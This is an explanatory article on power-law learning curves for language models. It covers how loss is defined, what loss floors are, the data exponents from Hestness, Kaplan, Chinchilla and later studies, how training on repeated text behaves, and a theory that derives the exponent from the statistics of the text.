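# How language model loss falls with more data: power laws in training and the sample efficiency of in-context learning

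## The two learning curves and the terms needed to read them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. Developers can improve its predictions by training it on more text, which changes the numbers inside the model (its weights). Users can also improve its answers, without changing the weights, by adding worked examples to the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. Each method gives a learning curve, a plot of how well the model predicts against how much data it has had, and researchers have fitted power laws to both. The exponent of a power law measures how quickly predictions improve with more data. Two exponents may not measure the same thing, so comparing them requires careful definitions.

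### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", a list of English words with their French translations, where "lait" should come next. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of them. Suppose it gives "lait" a probability of 0.8 (the numbers in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token). The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.8, or 0.22. At a probability of 0.01 the loss would be 4.61, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. Loss is measured in nats. The loss on a whole text is the average of the losses on its tokens (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the cross-entropy, and "loss" on its own refers to it.

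Loss is also commonly reported in bits, which come from using logarithms to base 2, as Greene (2026) does in *Compression and Intelligence*. A loss in bits is also the average number of bits needed to store a token when a compression program uses the model's predictions. One bit is 0.69 nats, so switching between the two rescales a curve without changing its exponent. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss in nats. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss and perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers and treats the two as equivalent. They rank models identically, but a power law in the loss is not a power law in the perplexity, so an exponent fitted to one does not apply to the other.

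Because loss is averaged over tokens, it also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, different tokenizers and data sets give different scores, which makes losses hard to compare across model families. Some researchers instead report loss per byte of text, which corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text.

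Pretraining lowers this loss. The weights start random. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, computes the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the passage more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Commercial assistants then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and to be helpful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. It therefore describes the raw predictor, not the finished assistant.

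In-context learning happens after training has stopped. Given only "milk:", the model might predict "eggs" or a price and give "lait" a probability of 0.001, a loss of 6.9 nats. Putting one pair, or demonstration, such as "bread: pain" in front might raise the probability to 0.3 and lower the loss to 1.2. With both pairs in front, the probability reaches the 0.8 from the earlier example, and the loss falls to 0.22. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the probability returns to 0.001 when a new prompt omits the pairs.

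### The part of the loss that data cannot remove

If the list continues with "milk: lait," the next item is another English word, but nothing in the prompt shows which one. If people who write such lists are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 nouns, the best any predictor can do is give each noun a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. A model that has learned less and assigns equal probability to 5,000 words of every kind has a loss of 8.52 nats. More training could remove the difference of 1.61 nats, which is called the reducible loss. The other 6.91 nats are irreducible because the text itself is that unpredictable.

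*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes cross-entropy as the sum of two terms, and this split is exact for any model. The first term is the entropy of the outcome given what came before, which depends only on the source of the data. It equals the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss when the true distribution is known. The second term is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

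Nobody knows the true distribution of real text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, go further and say that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generating model exists from which to compute it. Researchers can estimate a loss floor by fitting a curve to measured losses and finding where it levels out, but these estimates are rough. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) on educational web pages, and their fits put the floor at 3.18 in one case and 2.80 in another, which used a different formula and training set-up.

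### A power law with a floor

The usual formula for a learning curve is

L(n) = E + A / n^a

where n is the amount of data, E the irreducible loss, A a constant that sets the height of the curve, and a the exponent. When n is the number of training tokens, a is the data exponent. When n counts examples in the prompt, it is the in-context exponent. Under a power law, every doubling of the data removes the same share of the reducible loss. An exponential curve is much steeper in the long run, since there every *additional* example removes the same share.

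Move E to the left-hand side, take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − a · log n

which is a straight line with slope −a on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. The total loss L does not give a straight line. Its slope at any point is −a multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, and that share shrinks as data grows. An invented curve with a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 1/3 shows how large the effect is:

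| Data, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | – |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 | −0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.14 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.05 |

The reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 throughout, but a straight line fitted to the total losses would give an exponent between 0.05 and 0.19, depending on which rows it included. Exponents fitted with and without a floor therefore cannot be compared directly.

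The same thing happens with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues took published losses for six models of the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted loss against model size twice. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the error of the fit almost ten times larger. (The horizontal axis there was the number of parameters, meaning weights, but the arithmetic is the same for data.)

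A small error in the floor does less damage, but it still shifts the fitted exponent. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), raising the assumed floor for a set of character-level models from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte moved the fitted size exponent from 0.187 to 0.199. The exponent comes out too large if the floor is set too high and too small if it is set too low. The error matters most at the far end of the curve, where little reducible loss is left and a small mistake in E is large by comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends testing a fit on larger runs that were not used to produce it, and checking whether the remaining errors form a pattern.

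The floor of a measured curve need not be the entropy of the text, either. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted losses from the experiments behind their Chinchilla model with a formula in two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes E as the entropy of natural text, the second term as the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third as the loss added by training on a finite sample. As data increases for a model of fixed size, the third term goes to zero but the second does not, so the curve levels out above E. With the constants that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained by refitting the Chinchilla data, the loss of a one-billion-parameter model levels out at about 2.18, while E is 1.82. A larger model could remove that difference of 0.36, but more data could not.

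How much data does it take to halve the reducible loss? If k is the factor by which the data must grow, then A / (kn)^a has to equal half of A / n^a. So k^a = 2, and

k = 2^(1/a)

Halving the reducible loss takes twice the data at a = 1, 8 times at a = 1/3, and about 12 times at a = 0.28. The last two exponents are realistic. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) cites 0.28 for Chinchilla and about 1/3 for later training. It also cites 0.14 to 0.19 for early language models, where halving would take between 38 and 141 times the data. A learner that estimates a fixed table of word-pair frequencies by counting has an exponent of 1, so its reducible loss falls as 1/n.

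A small exponent also means that closing a small gap in loss takes much more data. At a = 0.28, a model whose reducible loss is 10% higher than another's needs about 40% more data to match it.

### Three horizontal axes

Novikov (2026) argues in the survey *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that calling a learning curve exponential or power-law is meaningless without saying what the horizontal axis measures. For language models, it could measure any of three quantities.

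The first axis is the number of training tokens. Points further to the right have had more training, so the weights differ from point to point. In the French example, one would give the same prompt to a model trained on a billion tokens, then to one trained on ten billion, and so on.

Loss can also be plotted against position in the context. The plot shows the average loss of a single model with fixed weights on the 10th token of a document, the 100th, the 1,000th, and so on. Loss falls along the document because the model has more preceding text to help it predict later tokens. The document can be ordinary text, such as a novel, and doesn't need to contain a task or demonstrations. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) separates this axis from the training axis, using one exponent for how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets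 longer and another for how fast loss falls with training tokens.

The third is the number of demonstrations. The weights are again fixed, but the unit is a whole worked example, which may be five tokens long or five hundred, and researchers usually score only the answer. Loss over the whole prompt and loss on the answer after k demonstrations can therefore behave quite differently for the same model and prompt.

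A power-law formula for loss does not show whether its variable is the amount of training data or the number of examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a study of how models come to learn from their prompts, assumes a loss of the form L(∞) + A/N^α, where N is the amount of training data and α describes how the network changes during training.

Loss can also be plotted against calendar time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and found a decline of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. These slopes are not data exponents and can't be converted into them without more information, because a company may change the amount of data, the size of the model and the training method all at once between two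 releases.

### Loss, error and accuracy

The vertical axis can also cause confusion because it may show accuracy, error or loss. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and error is the share it answers incorrectly. Both depend on whether the model's answer, usually its most probable one, matches the correct answer, while loss depends on how much probability the model gave the correct answer.

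In the "milk:" example, the probability of "lait" was 0.001 with no demonstrations, 0.3 with one and 0.8 with two. If the model still gave a higher probability, 0.4, to copying the English word "milk" after one demonstration, its top answer would be wrong until the second. Accuracy on this item would then jump from zero to one at the second demonstration, even though the first produced 5.7 of the 6.7 nats of improvement in loss. If more demonstrations raised the probability of "lait" from 0.8 to 0.99, the loss would drop from 0.22 to 0.01, but accuracy would not change.

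Averaging over many items smooths out such jumps but does not restore the original shape. Novikov notes that scoring actions as right or wrong, with an arbitrary cut-off, can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one, and regards the S as a product of the measuring scale. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) cites earlier findings that the log-probability of the next token follows a power law in the length of the context, and itself reports that in-context learning follows an S-shaped curve. The two findings are compatible because a probability must stay between zero and one, while its logarithm can keep changing long after the probability has flattened out.

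The choice of measure matters less when the model is nearly perfect. If a question has a single right answer and the model gives it a probability of 1 − ε, with ε small, then the loss is −ln(1 − ε), which is very nearly ε, so loss and the *probability* of error fall with the same exponent. They do not when ε is large, as it is in much of the published data on in-context learning.

### Counting examples: sample complexity and sample efficiency

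A learner's sample complexity at a given loss is the smallest number of examples it needs to reach that loss. For a power law, reaching a reducible loss of r takes n = (A / r)^(1/a) examples. No number of examples is enough to reach a loss below the learner's floor.

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples to reach the same performance. The ratio of the two example counts generally depends on the target performance, though it is constant if both learning curves have the same floor and the same exponent. For example, suppose that after n examples learner P has a loss of 1/√n and learner Q has a loss of 4/n, so neither curve has a floor. To reach a loss of 1/2, P needs 4 examples and Q needs 8, but to reach a loss of 1/8, P needs 64 and Q needs only 32.

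| Target loss | Examples P needs | Examples Q needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 400 |

At the low standard of 0.5, P is twice as efficient as Q, but at 0.01 it needs 25 times as many examples as Q. P starts from a better position and Q improves faster, which a single efficiency figure for either would hide. P would look like the better learner in an experiment that stopped after ten examples, and Q would in one that began at a hundred.

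## Training experiments: how loss falls as training data grows

To measure a data exponent, researchers train models on different amounts of text, record each model's loss on text held out of training (the validation or test loss), and fit a curve. Published exponents for language models range from about 0.07 to 0.37. Halving the reducible loss takes about 20,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.07 and about 6.5 times as much at 0.37. Much of the spread in exponents comes from the choice of formula and experimental design, and less from how well the models learn.

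### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran an early, broad set of these experiments at Baidu. They trained word-level recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on subsets of 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word data set. For each subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest validation loss. On logarithmic axes, the losses lay on a straight line with a slope of −0.066 (an exponent of 0.066). The fitted formula did not include a minimum loss, so doubling the text cut the total loss by 4.4%. Models that predict one character at a time gave exponents of 0.094 and 0.095 with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights.

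Changing the architecture moved the line up or down but did not change its slope, the power-law exponent. Four-layer networks did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones, and a quite different recurrent design did about as well. On the larger subsets, losses began to drift above the line, but better optimiser settings brought most of them back. A bend in a learning curve can therefore result from poor tuning as well as from an approaching floor on the loss.

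The same team also trained translation models and plotted the share of tokens they got wrong. The fits for two models of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 and included a constant for the error level at which each model ran out of capacity. When the team picked the best model size for each amount of data, the exponent was about 0.13.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same kind of experiment with transformers. They took one model of about 700 million parameters and trained it on fixed subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, stopping each run when the test loss ceased to fall. Across the whole study their data sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The fitted law was

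L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

again with no floor, so each doubling of the data takes 6.4% off the total loss. A joint fit to model size and data gave 0.103. It failed only on the smallest subset, where one pass through the text took just 40 weight updates. All the runs in the joint fit used the same amount of dropout, a guard against memorisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Kaplan and colleagues did not tune it to the size of the data set, and later work found that this kind of tuning matters a great deal when text is scarce.

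### Chinchilla and its replication

In their 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fitted the final losses with the additive formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data to a floor. The fit gave a floor of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.285, which the paper rounded to 0.28.

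Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula to the same experiments and got a data exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. They did not have the original numbers, so they extracted 245 runs from the image file of a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), and its colour gave the loss. The extracted losses were accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers that had very little data for their size.

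The exponent changed because the original fit had stopped too early. A fitting program starts from a guess at the five constants and keeps adjusting them until further adjustment barely reduces the error. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging made each reduction hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The original authors have confirmed this.

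Rounding introduced a separate error. Using 0.28 in place of 0.2849 overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. But even the unrounded constants fit the reconstructed data significantly worse than the new ones.

The early stop also made the error bars too narrow. The researchers had estimated uncertainty by refitting the curve to random resamples of their runs, but a program that barely moves from its starting point returns nearly the same answer every time. The paper gave an interval only 0.001 wide for a quantity computed from the two exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own standard error for the data exponent is 0.02, and the published exponent is four standard errors from their estimate. This standard error measures the scatter of the runs and does not account for mistakes in the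 fitting.

How can such different exponents describe the same runs? The floor makes up the difference. The table gives the loss that each set of constants predicts for a model so large that its size no longer limits it:

| Training tokens | Published constants (exponent 0.285, floor 1.69) | Replication (exponent 0.366, floor 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
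| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |
| 10 trillion | 1.775 | 1.854 |

The loss curves from the published constants and the replication's constants differ by at most 0.02 nats up to 100 billion tokens, then separate. The difference is much larger when measured in training tokens. Reaching a loss of 1.85 takes 1 trillion tokens under the published constants and about 13 trillion under the replication's.

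The floor also explains part of the gap between Chinchilla's exponents and Kaplan's 0.095, because Kaplan's figure is a slope of the total loss, floor included. With the replication's constants, the size of that slope for a very large model falls from 0.14 at 1 billion tokens to 0.07 at 10 billion. It passes 0.095 at about 4 billion tokens, which is within the range of dataset sizes in Kaplan's experiments. The comparison is rough because the texts, tokenizers and training methods differed.

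Kaplan and Hoffmann also disagreed about how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this disagreement to other causes, such as whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary and how to tune the optimiser at each scale. It also finds that Hoffmann's recommended split is robust. The replication supports that split too. Its constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the constants they published imply about 70.

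### Many curves fit the same losses

The exponent remains uncertain even after correcting the early stop. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for all the curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard Chinchilla procedure returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

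Some of this ambiguity comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%, depending on the data. Better fitting does not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best fit whose implied compute differed 75-fold.

These comparisons assume that the additive formula is right. In that formula, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two large grids of training runs. One, called Farseer, came from other researchers and has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The team trained the other grid itself: 134 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. On the Farseer grid, where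 they measured the effect directly, extra data generally helped larger models more. They therefore raised the two terms together to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. For a very large model, the first term in the brackets vanishes, and the reducible loss falls with exponent β × k. For Farseer, the fitted k was 0.41, and the data exponent dropped from 0.24 to about 0.16. For the team's own grid, the fitted k was 0.31, and the data exponent dropped from 0.31 to about 0.20. The floors also dropped.

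To test whether the new, coupled formula is better or only more flexible, Videau and colleagues held back runs with both larger models and more data than those used in the fit. On their own grid, which had only three such runs, the additive formula missed the losses by 5.2% on average and the coupled formula by 0.7%. On Farseer, the error fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The additive formula had explained over 99% of the variation inside both grids, so its close fit there did not reveal the larger errors outside the measured range. On the original Chinchilla data, the fitted k was closer to 1, and the two formulas did about equally well.

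### New text or more training steps?

The experiments so far follow two designs. In the first, Hestness, Kaplan and their colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data until the loss stopped improving, and recorded the best loss. This measures how much a model can learn from a given amount of text, which is what sample complexity describes.

Chinchilla's models processed essentially all of their training text only once. In single-pass training, the number of tokens equals the number of weight updates times the number of tokens per update, so a run on more text usually also has more updates. A developer with plenty of fresh text can use the resulting curve to predict the loss from a longer run, but the curve cannot separate the benefit of new text from the benefit of further training.

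*Neural Scaling Universality* argues that loss falls with the number of training updates, weighted by their size, and that the data law appears only because training on more tokens in a single pass also means making more updates. The authors refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla losses with the data exponent fixed at 1/3, between the published value and the replication's, and found good agreement. They conclude that once a data set is large and varied enough, a developer might lower the loss by reusing text.

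Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for training steps with practically unlimited text. Part of the loss falls as a power law in the number of steps, with an exponent of 0.76, compared with 0.095 for the size of the data set. The two exponents are not directly comparable because the law for steps has a separate term for model size that acts as a floor. To find out whether extra steps can replace new text, researchers have to train on the same text more than once.

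### Training on the same text again

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can't rely on Chinchilla's law when compute outgrows the supply of text because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, the law assumes that the model sees each token only once.

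In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a law for repeated text. It keeps the additive formula but replaces the token count with an effective amount of data, which grows with each extra pass through the text (an epoch) and gradually levels off. According to the summary in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a modest number of repeats was nearly as good as fresh text, and later ones added less and less.

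Under the law fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues, training for another epoch never raises the loss. But when Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text, the validation loss eventually rose because the model was memorising its training text. Using a larger model did not solve the problem. With the number of epochs tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs but excluded most of them when fitting the law.

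The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update to discourage memorisation. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned, larger models again had lower loss. Based on a fit over model size, the estimated loss of an infinitely large model was 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 without the stronger weight decay.

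Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their outputs. With both the number and the size of the models extrapolated to infinity, the loss of this ensemble came to 3.17. They converted each gain into data by asking how many tokens the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method, trained on 200 million tokens | Data saving, extrapolated to infinite size | Data saving, best result actually trained |
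|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay, one model | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The right-hand column is more reliable. The figure of 5.17 comes from two extrapolations, first over the number of models and then over their size. The conversion into data is better supported, because 5.17 times 200 million is about 1 billion tokens, and the team had trained the standard method on up to 1.6 billion.

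An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but one small model can be trained to keep most of its benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also tried repetition and ensembles when further training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

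To test whether the savings would last with more text, Kim and colleagues repeated the work at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data law to each method. The exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors (1.89 to 1.96) were so close that the fits predict lasting savings. The fits also agree with what Hestness and colleagues saw in 2017, that better training lowered the curve without making it steeper. The evidence is thin, though, because each curve has three constants and only four points. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses the same curve to convert its gains into equivalent amounts of data, so its figures depend on the same exponent and floor.

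Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on smaller data sets, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They confirmed the effect of weight decay. Tuning it along with the rest of the training set-up lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. They then had the models also predict tokens in passages with some of the words blanked out. They estimate that, for infinitely large models, this has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text. With 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, it lowered the measured loss by 0.03 nats.

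Their losses departed from the additive formula in the same way as those of Videau and colleagues, since extra text helped large models more than small ones. They too fitted a coupled formula, and tested it by predicting the losses at 400 million tokens from those on smaller data sets. The coupled formula's typical error was 0.006 nats, against 0.031 for the additive formula. For an infinitely large model, the coupled formula gives an exponent of 0.125 and a loss floor of 0.31.

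Those constants look incompatible with Kim's, although both teams used text from the same public collection of web pages. Near the amounts of data the teams tested, the curves have nearly the same slope. At 200 million tokens, the slope of the total loss is about −0.11 on Xu's curve and −0.10 on Kim's curve for single models with tuned weight decay. But at 10 trillion tokens, Xu's curve gives a loss of 1.02, while none of Kim's curves can go below 1.89.

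The same pattern runs through the other experiments:

| Experiment | Training tokens | Formula | Floor | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | 0.1% to 40% of Billion Word | Power law | None | 0.066 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 22 million to 23 billion | Power law | None | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 billion to 500 billion | Additive | 1.69 | 0.285 |
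| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 5 billion to 500 billion | Additive | 1.82 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 1 billion to 512 billion | Additive | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Same runs | 1 billion to 512 billion | Coupled | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | 316 million to 316 billion | Additive | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Same runs | 316 million to 316 billion | Coupled | 1.14 | 0.20 |
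| Kim and colleagues | 200 million to 1.6 billion, repeated | Power law with floor | 1.89 to 1.96 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million to 400 million, repeated | Coupled | 0.31 | 0.125 |

Floors from different data sets are not on a common scale, but fits to the same runs can be compared. In all three pairs of such fits, the fit with the higher floor also has the higher exponent. A data exponent is therefore of little use for judging how fast a model learns unless its floor and formula are also given.

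In Kim's experiments, repeating the text helped, but even with strong weight decay the best number of epochs was only 8 or 16. At 200 million tokens, then, more training steps cannot fully replace new text. Whether they can with larger data sets remains open, since *Neural Scaling Universality* makes its claim for large and varied data sets, and Chinchilla's were 25 to 2,500 times larger than Kim's.

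### Why the curve has this shape, and how far it extends

The theories of the power law that Hestness and colleagues knew of in 2017 mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far larger than any they measured in language. Newer theories come closer to the measured exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives the exponent from the text, while *Neural Scaling Universality* derives it from the way networks turn scores into probabilities. Both can produce a curve like the measured one, so a good fit is not enough to choose between them.

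*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and 1 billion to 300 billion tokens of training data. Models learn individual tokens in steps, at very different times, and the distribution of those times roughly follows a power law. Adding up the steps reproduces the smooth decline in total loss. This explains why the decline is smooth, but not why the learning times are distributed that way.

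The experiments also cannot show that an exponent holds beyond the range of the fit. Kaplan's formula, for example, drops below 1.82, the floor in the Chinchilla replication, at about 100 billion tokens, only four times the size of the full WebText2 data set. The two studies used different text, so 1.82 need not be the floor for WebText2, but a formula with no floor must eventually fall below the entropy of any text. Kaplan and colleagues expected their line to flatten at some point but saw no sign of it in their data. Six years later, with up to 512 billion tokens, Videau and colleagues still had no run large enough for the loss to level out. They could measure the total loss at each point, but not how much of it more data could remove.

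## Theories of the data exponent and their tests

More careful fitting of training losses will not settle the data exponent, because a higher exponent combined with a higher loss floor can fit the same losses about as well. A theory that predicted the exponent from some other measurement would provide an independent check. Researchers have attributed the exponent to the distance between related words in a text, to how often a model needs each skill or fact, to the geometry of the data, and to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. These explanations disagree about whether training on a different corpus would change the exponent.

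### An exponent computed from text statistics

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, predicts the exponent from two properties of a corpus. The idea is that more training text lowers the loss mainly by letting a model use words further back in the context.

The derivation begins with pairs of tokens n positions apart. If "salt" and "pepper" had nothing to do with each other, the chance of finding them n positions apart would be the product of their separate frequencies. The difference between the actual chance and that product is their covariance. Cagnetta and colleagues put the covariances of all pairs in the vocabulary into one matrix and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix. In real text this strength falls with distance roughly as

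C(n) ∝ n^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

A model sees only a sample of the language. Frequencies estimated from P training tokens have random errors of about P^(−1/2), so quadrupling the text halves them. The pattern at distance n stands out from this noise once n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), up to a constant, and that takes a number of tokens proportional to n^(2β). Solving for n gives the longest context that the model can learn to use:

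n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token easier to predict. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which is the lowest loss that any predictor can reach with that much context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A model that can use only n*(P) tokens of context cannot do better than the entropy at that length. Putting the usable context into the entropy law gives

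L(P) − H_∞ ∝ [P^(1/(2β))]^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is γ/(2β).

This last step assumes that once a distance becomes usable, the model quickly learns to use it well. If the remaining errors at usable distances shrink only as P^(−δ), and δ is smaller than γ/(2β), those errors dominate and the exponent is δ. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this slower decay in shallow networks and models that count word sequences, but not in transformers.

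### What the measurements gave

The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting token pairs. This method doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they trained models and recorded the loss at each position. This loss can only overestimate H_n. For short contexts, the losses leveled off as training text increased, and different architectures, including one that is not a transformer, gave matching values.

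| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, smallest five data sizes (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all data sizes used (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much text and removes 20% of the reducible loss. Both measured exponents agree with the predictions, though the WikiText prediction is loose. Its range of 0.116 to 0.166 means halving the reducible loss could take from 65 to about 390 times as much data. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger data sets are added to the fit, and with all twelve sizes it only just overlaps the predicted range.

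The theory also predicts how the loss behaves at each context length. Plotting the loss at the position with n preceding tokens against P gives one curve for every n. Longer contexts have lower curves, but they need more text before they help. If that threshold grows as n^(2β) and the height of the curve falls as n^(−γ), then dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should move all the curves onto one. For GPT-2-style models, the rescaled curves did line up on both corpora, and the match became visibly worse when the team moved β outside its error range. The results also supported the fast-learning assumption, since the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than P^(−0.185).

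One model, a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, did not fit the prediction. Its curves overlapped best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. A β of 0.65 would give a data exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss still fell at a rate consistent with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

A larger difficulty is that the formula describes reducible loss, but the team fitted γ and the measured learning curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting the floor, H_∞. The results are slopes of the total loss, like Kaplan's 0.095. If 55% of the loss were reducible, a slope of 0.185 would correspond to an exponent of 1/3 above the floor. Since the omission affects both the prediction and the measurement, they may still agree because the theory is correct.

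The test also covers only short distances between tokens. At the largest data sizes, usable context reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The correlations on WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. The theory therefore implies that the data exponent should change once usable context passes that distance.

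Other measurements support parts of the argument. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the entropy of many English texts keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, and that models learn the long-range part only gradually during training. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, also conclude that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length. It is less certain that entropy follows a single power law over the whole range. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives such a law from randomly generated grammars. The law fits most measured curves well, but for the Qwen and Llama models entropy initially appears to fall faster than a power law.

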